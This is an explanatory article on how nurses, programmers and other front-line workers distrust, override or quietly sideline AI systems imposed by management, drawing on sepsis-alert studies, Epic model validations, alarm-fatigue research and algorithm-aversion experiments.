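# What happens when front-line users distrust and sideline AI systems imposed from above

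## Imposed AI systems and the ways people set them aside

Many organisations now require staff to work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems they did not choose. For example, a hospital adds an alert to its patient records, a software company tells programmers to write code with an assistant, and an army forms a human–autonomy team, in which people share a task with a machine that can act partly on its own. Staff rarely have the authority to remove the system, but they usually keep some control over how much it affects their work, and those who distrust it tend to use that control. The pattern predates present-day AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on why people depend on machines or refuse to, cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers in the 1980s.

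A front-line user is someone whose work the system is meant to support, such as a nurse, soldier, caseworker or programmer. A mandate is an instruction from above to use the system. Sidelining is any response that leaves the system with less influence on the work than those who imposed it intended.

### An invented hospital

Managers at a hypothetical hospital buy an AI system without asking the nurses whether they want it. The system reads every ward patient's record and estimates the chance that the patient will deteriorate within hours. When the estimate crosses a threshold, an alert covers part of the nurse's screen. Hospital policy requires the nurse to open the alert, go to the bedside and record what she found. For the first few weeks, the nurses go every time. Within months they are dismissing most alerts, many within a second or two, but the managers' monthly figures still show a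 response to nearly every one. This is nominal oversight, which is supervision that exists in procedures and records but does not affect outcomes.

The health company Kaiser Permanente uses a similar system, called Advance Alert Monitor, at 21 hospitals in Northern California, and told KQED that it saves about 500 lives a year. In April 2024, nurses rallied outside a Kaiser building in San Francisco with signs that read "Trust Nurses Not AI". The company's figure is compatible with the nurses' anger, since the system can save lives across 21 hospitals even if most of the alerts a given nurse sees are wrong.

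### How strong a mandate can be

The weakest mandates are barely mandates, since the system is available but the nurse can choose whether to open it. At the next level, managers expect staff to use it. In a memo reported by Fortune (2025), the head of the e-commerce company Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". The memo also said that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, which takes the mandate to a third level, where managers measure use. Some employers use much cruder measures than review questions. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on employers who require staff to consume a set number of tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter use) or log a set amount of time on AI platforms.

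At the fourth degree, the organization requires use and penalizes those who refuse. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave its engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants and fired those who had not, according to *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

The strongest mandates need no manager to enforce them, because the system is designed so that work cannot proceed without it. A hospital could lock a patient's record until the nurse has answered an alert. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes a ward procedure that comes close to this. When a vital sign stayed outside the normal range for ten minutes, it flashed on the display until someone acknowledged it, and the software time-stamped the acknowledgement. If no one acknowledged it, the nurse got a reminder after 15 minutes, and the alert went to the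 senior nurse in charge after 30.

Even this design only forces the nurse to acknowledge the alert. She still decides whether to look at the patient any differently, and she may or may not believe the alert.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the system will help in a situation where its failure could harm the user. Reliance is letting the system's output decide or change an action. Lee and See distinguished the two because the research they reviewed used "trust" in several senses. Some researchers meant an expectation, others meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and a few meant the vulnerable state itself. To sort these out, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Strictly,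 trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour. A researcher who defines trust as the behaviour will attribute to trust effects that come from workload or from the operator's confidence in her own skill.

Circumstances often keep people from using a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In the invented hospital, a nurse who thinks the alerts are usually right closes one unread because the patient in the next bed has stopped breathing.

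People may also do the opposite and rely on a system they distrust, simply because a superior can punish them for refusing. A programmer who thinks the coding assistant writes bad code may accept its suggestions anyway if colleagues have lost their jobs for holding out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an alert flagged a patient of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center disputes her reading of the rules.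 It told the Journal that the protocol is recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care. Perhaps both accounts are sincere, and Beebe understood the rule to be somewhat stricter than the hospital intended.

She may not be unusual. National Nurses United, a union with a stake in the question, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24 per cent said AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17 per cent could override the algorithm themselves, 34 per cent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 per cent could not override it at all.

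Fear is only one reason people rely on AI they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who rated human teachers as more trustworthy than AI but used the AI anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. The sample is small, but it shows that people can rely on AI they distrust without being required to use it. People can also avoid AI for reasons other than distrust. In a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers competing for contract extensions relied less on AI when a human-resources evaluator could see them use it. They feared that visible reliance would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of distrust, whether use is high or low.

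Ideally, people's reliance on a system is calibrated, which means they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement with the system is no evidence of calibrated reliance. Someone who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system will do well, but she is merely complying and will follow its errors too. Their review found only 22 studies that measured calibrated reliance properly, and 20 of those used novices, so the laboratory evidence has little direct bearing on an experienced nurse who is ordered to use a system. Algorithm aversion, a narrower idea than distrust, means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to perform better.

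### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The most widely used terms for mistakes in how people rely on automation date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with it into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Both worked in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together.

*Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong or failing to check on it. Later writers often call this automation bias. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, which Parasuraman and Riley found was commonly caused by false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is, so the alarm has a low positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Military researchers soon took up both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation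 Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from the observation that operators often commit both errors.

Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* to mean designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with it, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser hospital in Modesto, California, made a complaint that fits this definition when interviewed for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in early 2026. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with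 care teams. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so on their account, when nurses ignore alerts, the managers' decisions may be as much a cause as the nurses' own.

Two of the scheme's terms are hard to apply when a system is mandatory. "Use" is voluntary by definition, so a nurse who must answer an alert is not using the system in that sense. "Disuse" in the strict sense means not relying on a system that would have improved the result, so a nurse who ignores a false alert has not committed it. A count of dismissed alerts does not show whether relying on them would have improved the result, though managers frequently treat it as a measure of disuse.

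### Hidden or open, hostile or not

Parasuraman and Riley's terms rate the outcome but do not describe what a reluctant user does. To describe that, it is more useful to ask whether users hide their behavior from the people who imposed the system and whether they intend to harm the system.

| Response | In the invented hospital | Hidden? | Meant to harm the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A nurse tells her manager that she will not act on the alerts | No | No |
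| Quiet non-use | She leaves alerts unopened | Usually | No |
| Override | She reads the alert, disagrees and treats the patient her own way | Usually not | No |
| Pretended use | She records a bedside check that she did not make | Yes | No |
| Workaround | She telephones the doctor directly and fills in the alert form hours later | Often | No |
| Sabotage | She enters false readings so that the system misfires before a review | Nearly always | Yes |

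It takes some nerve to refuse openly. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse ordered intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. He was told to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without the extra fluid.

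Quiet non-use is much less visible and has to be inferred from gaps in the records. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports 895 automated alerts in a children's intensive care unit and 503 completed follow-up checks by bedside nurses. Only 40 of those checks left the nurse concerned about sepsis. The other 392 alerts had no completed check, and the count alone cannot show whether nurses had stopped believing the alerts or were busy.

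An override differs from non-use because the user has seen the recommendation and decided otherwise. If the software asks for a reason, the organisation learns something from the override. Pretended use is activity that registers as use but does not affect the work, so the organisation loses that information. Pretended use tends to appear where managers track metrics. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on warehouse workers who appear to comply while their "work games" subvert the metrics. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the work done that avoids part of the required system. Sabotage is an act intended to make the system fail or look worse than it is, and is the only behaviour marked "yes" in the last column.

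Which response a person chooses probably depends on how safe it is to disagree aloud. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 27 per cent as inclined to over-trust AI, 41 per cent as balanced and 32 per cent as resistant. The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override and also felt least able to speak up in their teams. Clej and colleagues suggest that nurses in such teams may hide their overrides. This is a plausible conjecture, but the survey recorded only intentions, at a single moment.

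### Cases on the boundary

A nurse may dismiss an alert because she noticed a problem with the patient's breathing an hour ago, called the doctor and started treatment. The log records her dismissal just as it would that of a colleague who no longer reads alerts at all. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten doctors and nurses in Chicago, whose reasons for dismissing alerts included that the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis. An intensive-care nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* has a different reason. When the same alarm keeps sounding for a patient admitted days ago, she will "just press the button to silence it" without checking. The first nurse agrees with the alert, and it could not have improved her care, so her dismissal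 is neither an override nor disuse. The second may be right most of the time, but she has no means of knowing when she is wrong. Dismissal rates cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on whether the patient's care would have changed if the nurse had read the alert and believed it.

*A nurse breaks the rules to make the system work.* The clinicians in Chicago complained that they could not reopen an alert screen after closing it, which made it hard to discuss the alert with a doctor. Suppose that nurses in the invented hospital copy each alert onto paper, against policy. This is a workaround by any ordinary definition, yet it gives the system more influence over care. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of AI in one organisation, argues that such acts complete an unfinished system and should not count as deviations from it. That seems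 right for the paper notes but wrong for the late form-filling in the table. Whether a workaround sidelines the system depends on whether it reduces the system's influence over care.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a March 2026 review, covered 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. It reports that in some cases staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them. A nurse who switches off an alarm so that she can attend to her patients is engaging in quiet non-use. Although she deliberately stops the system from doing its job, she isn't trying to make it fail as a product or look bad to its buyers. It would be sabotage if she switched it off during the week of an evaluation, hoping that a missed emergency would end the system's use. The danger to the patient and the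 log entry are the same in both cases. Surveys that ask workers whether they have "sabotaged" an AI system are also hard to interpret, because the answer depends on a purpose that only the worker knows.

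## When distrust of a system is justified

A nurse who ignores most of a hospital's alerts may have judged them correctly. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, so by their definition distrust is always a mistake. In ordinary speech, though, someone can be right to distrust a bad system, and in Lee and See's terms her low trust is well calibrated.

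Calibrated reliance extends the idea from attitude to behaviour. Each time an alert appears, the nurse follows or rejects it, and the alert turns out to be right or wrong.

| | The alert is right | The alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | She catches the deterioration early | Overreliance: she makes a needless response |
| She rejects it | Disuse: the patient loses the benefit | She saves her time for other patients |

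With perfect calibration, every case would fall in the top-left or bottom-right cell. No nurse achieves this, because she learns whether an alert was right only after she has decided how to respond. She can still be better or worse at telling right alerts from wrong ones. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely a person's trust matches differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether that trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A nurse who correctly believes that one alert in seven is right, but treats them all alike, is accurate on average but cannot tell which alerts are right.

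A sceptical temperament doesn't seem to help people much in noticing a system's failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They call the result unexpected, and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

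### When to act on an alert

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, given everything the nurse can see. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a right alert and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. She should act when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In other words, *B*/*C* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of false alerts for each true one.

Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate. The system detects 16 of the 20 (80 per cent) and misses four. It also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 patients (10 per cent). Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of 14 per cent. With about six false alerts for each true one, responding to alerts is worthwhile only if the benefit of a needed response is more than about six times the burden of a needless one.

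The predictive value is low mainly because deterioration is rare. Detecting all 20 patients would raise it only to 17 per cent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 25 per cent.

When six out of seven alerts are false, whether a nurse should answer them depends on how many needless responses it is worth making to catch one deterioration early. If it is worth 50, she should answer every alert. If it is worth only four, and she has nothing else to go on, she should answer none of them, even though 16 of the flagged patients will deteriorate.

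Whether a nurse is justified in not acting on an alert depends largely on what "acting" involves. Reading an alert takes seconds. Going to the bedside might take ten minutes, and 98 needless visits would use more than 16 hours of nursing time. Starting treatment can harm a patient who didn't need it. The rule applies to each of these actions separately, so a nurse can be justified in refusing to start treatment based on an alert but not in closing it unread.

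The nurse and her managers may also agree on *p* but disagree about how to weigh a caught case against a needless response. US federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* points out, so a hospital has its own reasons to value each caught case highly. Needless responses take up time the nurse owes to other patients. If managers mistake this disagreement for doubt about accuracy, they will offer her accuracy figures, which don't address her concern. Lee and See similarly observe of trust in general that demonstrating a system's reliability may not win people over if they are concerned about the purpose behind it.

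### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to set aside a good prediction. A formula predicts with high accuracy whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should drop the prediction, because the formula has no input for broken legs.

Such cases are common on hospital wards. Suppose an alert goes off because a patient's pulse is racing, and the bedside nurse knows that he has just climbed a flight of stairs with a physiotherapist. Suppose a harmless explanation like this accompanies half of the false alerts but only one in 20 of the true ones. Alerts with such an explanation then include 49 false ones for every 0.8 true ones, or about 61 to one. For a colleague at a central monitoring station who doesn't know about the stairs, the ratio is still six to one. If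 an early catch is worth 20 needless responses, the colleague should act on the alert and the bedside nurse should not.

Once she has used her knowledge to set aside the alerts with a harmless explanation, about 15 true alerts and 49 false ones remain, or roughly three false alerts for each true one. Rejecting alerts selectively makes the system more useful to her than to a nurse who obeys all of them.

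Melissa Beebe's objection to the sepsis alert in Sacramento was a broken-leg argument, because she believed the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. By contrast, the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw in Nevada made the prescribed fluids much more dangerous without making sepsis any less likely, so it raised *C* and left *p* unchanged.

But the exception is easy to abuse. A fact counts as new information only if the system has not already used it. A nurse who dismisses an alert because the patient's blood pressure is normal may be counting that reading twice, since the model has probably used it already. A broken leg is also easy to verify and nearly settles the question, which is seldom true of a feeling that the patient looks fine. Such a feeling may well carry information, but to find out how much, someone would have to compare the nurse's dismissals with the patients'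 outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of justified distrust concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of the hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. An alert had a 12 per cent chance of being right, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

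Epic had reported much better results, with an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the Michigan team's 0.63. (The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.) Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor is already worried.

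In 183 of the 843 sepsis cases the model flagged at Michigan, the patient had not received timely antibiotics. If an alert helps only when staff would otherwise have been late, one alert in 38 was useful, counting false alarms. For a clinician deciding whether to act on the alerts, that figure matters more than the 12 per cent. It is probably too harsh, since an alert might also speed up care in ways that the antibiotic records do not capture, but clinicians there who gave the alerts little weight had good reason to.

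One before-and-after study supports using the Epic model. It found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model was introduced. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite the study but warn that it relied on billing codes. Staff who had become more alert to sepsis may also have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

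In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on a hospital's own patients. Three 2026 evaluations show how much it has improved. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned second version at three Boston-area hospitals. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained one across the Mass General Brigham system.

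| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned locally | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 60% | 20% |
| Dutta and colleagues, lower alert threshold | 2, trained locally | 82% | 11% |

Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at all four of Wong's sites, where its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. That statistic does not reflect how rare sepsis is, so *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends judging such systems by their predictive value and the number of patients staff must evaluate per case found. By those measures version 2 is better, but most of its alerts are still false. The untuned version at Tuttle's hospitals produced six false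 alerts for each true one, almost exactly the ratio in the invented hospital.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because they count each patient once. Tuttle's study judges a sepsis patient by the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and the others credit an alert if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. But a nurse gets alerts one at a time and wants to know about the next few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction separately, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the number of false alerts per true one rose from six to 24. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within 12 hours.

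The two teams disagree about whether to mute further alerts for a patient for eight hours after one goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it substantially reduces the number of alerts. In Tuttle's simulation, it lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, close to chance, probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes a later, correct one.

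Dutta and colleagues come closest to applying the decision rule. They used decision curve analysis, which takes the probability of sepsis at which a clinician would think treatment worthwhile (*C* divided by *B* + *C* in the terms used above) and estimates whether using the model at that threshold does more good than harm. They found a net benefit only where false alarms had minor consequences. No score, however high, gave a predictive value above 50 per cent. The current version may well justify a quick look at the patient, but it gives much weaker support to a rule that an alert must trigger treatment, and a nurse who resists such a rule is not being unreasonable.

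None of this supports a general distrust of sepsis alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) quotes positive predictive values from 5.8 to 54 per cent for alerts in emergency departments. That means about 16 false alerts for each true one at the bottom of the range, and fewer than one at the top.

### Crying wolf

Few users do calculations like these. They judge a system by the alerts they have seen, and a run of false ones may make them slow to respond to a true one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

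*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports experiments on alerts that warn pilots of conflicting air traffic, in which compliance fell as false alarms became more common. Hospital studies show a similar pattern, though much of their evidence is self-reported. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Several of the studies covered in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* also link frequent, unspecific alerts to slower or weaker responses.

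*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* measured what doctors found during colonoscopy with AI, rather than relying on self-report. Both systems mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination, and both detected every lesion on their own. But in about 3,000 patients, only the system with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6 per cent, led doctors to find significantly more lesions than they did unaided. Doctors may have disbelieved the other system's alerts, but the false alarms may instead have distracted them, or the two products may have differed in some other way.

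Disbelief in alerts is generally hard to separate from alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes cognitive overload, where a clinician has too much to process, from desensitisation, where repeated exposure to the same alert dulls the response. A clinician could suffer from either and still think the alerts are usually right. Disbelief can also occur without any fatigue. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the alerts at work were not effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue". A hospital that surveyed its staff only about fatigue would miss this person's disbelief.

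The main evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from real air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. The alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close, and 47 per cent of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

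A comparison of only five facilities could have missed a modest effect. But the result also fits the decision rule quite well. With 53 per cent of alerts correct, responding is worthwhile even if the benefit is slightly smaller than the harm of a needless response, so controllers had little reason to start ignoring alerts. They were also watching the traffic themselves and could check an alert at a glance, which a nurse three rooms away cannot do.

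Other aviation figures look worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts got no response, but many of them were very brief. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African control system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Even there, a glance at the radar would be justified under the rule, because the effort of looking is so small compared with the harm of a collision.

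When a system starts to produce more false alerts, people should act on fewer of them, so a drop in compliance is not in itself evidence that the users are at fault. The cry-wolf effect does harm when users also stop making the easy check that would show which alerts are true.

### Distrust of a version that has gone

Developers can fix a system faster than its users change their minds. Lee and See describe trust as dependent on history. It starts from people's own experience with similar systems, second-hand reports and gossip, and in some people it barely changes when the automation's capability does. The problem grows as updates become more frequent. Epic took four years to replace its sepsis model, but developers of general-purpose AI models now replace them within months. A programmer who gave up on a coding assistant in the spring may still be avoiding it in autumn because of a version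 that has since been replaced.

Suppose an update cuts the false-alarm rate in the invented hospital from 10 to 4 per cent. False alerts fall to 39 while true ones stay at 16, so the predictive value doubles to 29 per cent. If an early catch justifies four needless responses, the nurse was right to reject the old alerts but would be wrong to reject the new ones. However, she would struggle to notice the change. Of the next ten alerts she follows up, she can expect about three to be right, up from one or two, and there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that she will see two or fewer. If she has stopped following up alerts, she will not see the improvement.

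Something close to this happened at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Each switched its sepsis alerts from version 1 to version 2 without otherwise changing how staff worked. On the same patients, the new alerts were right nearly twice as often as the old ones would have been. The researchers did not measure whether clinicians trusted the new alerts more or responded to them differently, so it is unknown how long any distrust of the old alerts lasted.

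Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1. A nurse who changes jobs could bring a justified distrust of version 1 to a ward that uses version 2, or rely on version 1 because version 2 worked well for her.

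## Algorithm aversion in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether people reject good advice from an algorithm, whereas on a hospital ward nobody can be sure at the time whether the nurse or the alert is right. Researchers set a forecasting task with known answers, supply a model that forecasts better than people do, and count how many participants still reject it. Many do, and this finding has become a standard explanation for why staff sideline AI. But later experiments found that some people prefer algorithms, and rejecting a better one may not always be a mistake.

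### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as a business school's admissions officer. Participants saw information about a real applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well that person had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. The researchers had also built a statistical model from the same data. They told participants that it was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, but not that it outperformed people.

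The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups before the paid round. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets side by side, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend entirely on their own forecasts or entirely on the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

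People who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, although it was the better choice for everyone. Four more studies varied the task, the bonus or the human alternative to the model.

| Study | Participants | Task | Rival to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' percentiles | Own forecasts | 22.1 | 26.6 |
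| 2 | 206 | Students' percentiles | Own forecasts | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | US states ranked by air passengers | Own forecasts | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states ranked by air passengers | Own forecasts | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' percentiles | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 | 26.6 |

Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model's forecasts next to a human's, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even those 610 were generally less willing to bet on the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing a human forecaster make larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

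Some of the lost confidence was justified, because participants had initially expected too many perfect predictions. Those with no experience of the state task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was still far too many. Experience made estimates of the model's average error less accurate, though. People with no experience thought it would miss by 5.1 ranks, and those who had seen both forecasters thought 6.5, when the true figure was about 4.3. Average error mattered financially because the bonus shrank by 15 cents for every rank of error.

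Some people also chose not to use the model because they were confident in their own forecasts. In study 2, a few dozen participants could earn the dollar by coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts, and they chose the model less often than the other participants did, though they were no less confident in it.

Algorithm aversion is modest in some results. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a direct replication of Study 3a because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 per cent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. The drop was eight points, and most of those who had seen the model perform still bet on it.

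### Before the first mistake

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who knew nothing of the algorithm's record, and found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

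If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. In the main experiments the advice was an average of other people's answers, so the researchers could vary only the label, truthfully crediting the advice either to those people or to an algorithm.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. People moved their guesses 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when it was labelled as coming from humans. The figures were 37 and 21 per cent for the chart positions of pop songs, and 38 and 26 per cent even for guesses about how much one stranger would like another on a date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they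 expected people to favour the human advice.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues reran the state-ranking task without showing anyone a track record, and 88 per cent of participants bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecast, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own. People seem to start out fairly favourable to algorithms, though less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and to become less favourable once they see errors.

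The participants who most resemble front-line users were 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Logg and colleagues asked them and 301 members of the public the same four forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

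The professionals discounted advice from people too, so this is not really algorithm aversion. If experienced nurses behave the same way, they would resist a call from the central monitoring station about as much as an automated alert. But the evidence that discounting advice made the professionals less accurate is thin. It rests on three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12 per cent chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline.

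People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the estimate of one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate that combined 314 people's answers. The best way to use one stranger's estimate is to average it with one's own, which gives it a weight of 50 per cent, but participants gave it 24 per cent. According to Logg and colleagues, participants should have adopted the combined estimate outright, a weight of 100 per cent, but they gave it 34 per cent.

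### What people think the task is

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, found that preferences also depend on whether a task seems objective or subjective. They ran Facebook advertisements that offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 per cent of people clicked on the advertisement for the human and 0.5 per cent on the one for the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 per cent. A click requires no commitment and may show only curiosity, but more than 56,000 people took part in the two advertising experiments.

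How objective a task seemed to people was easy to change. Castelo and colleagues asked participants how much they would rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance was 0.41 on the researchers' measure after the first description and 0.22 after the second. The gap almost closed when participants also read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises a second advertising experiment, in which an algorithmic dating service drew more clicks when its advertisement said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner.

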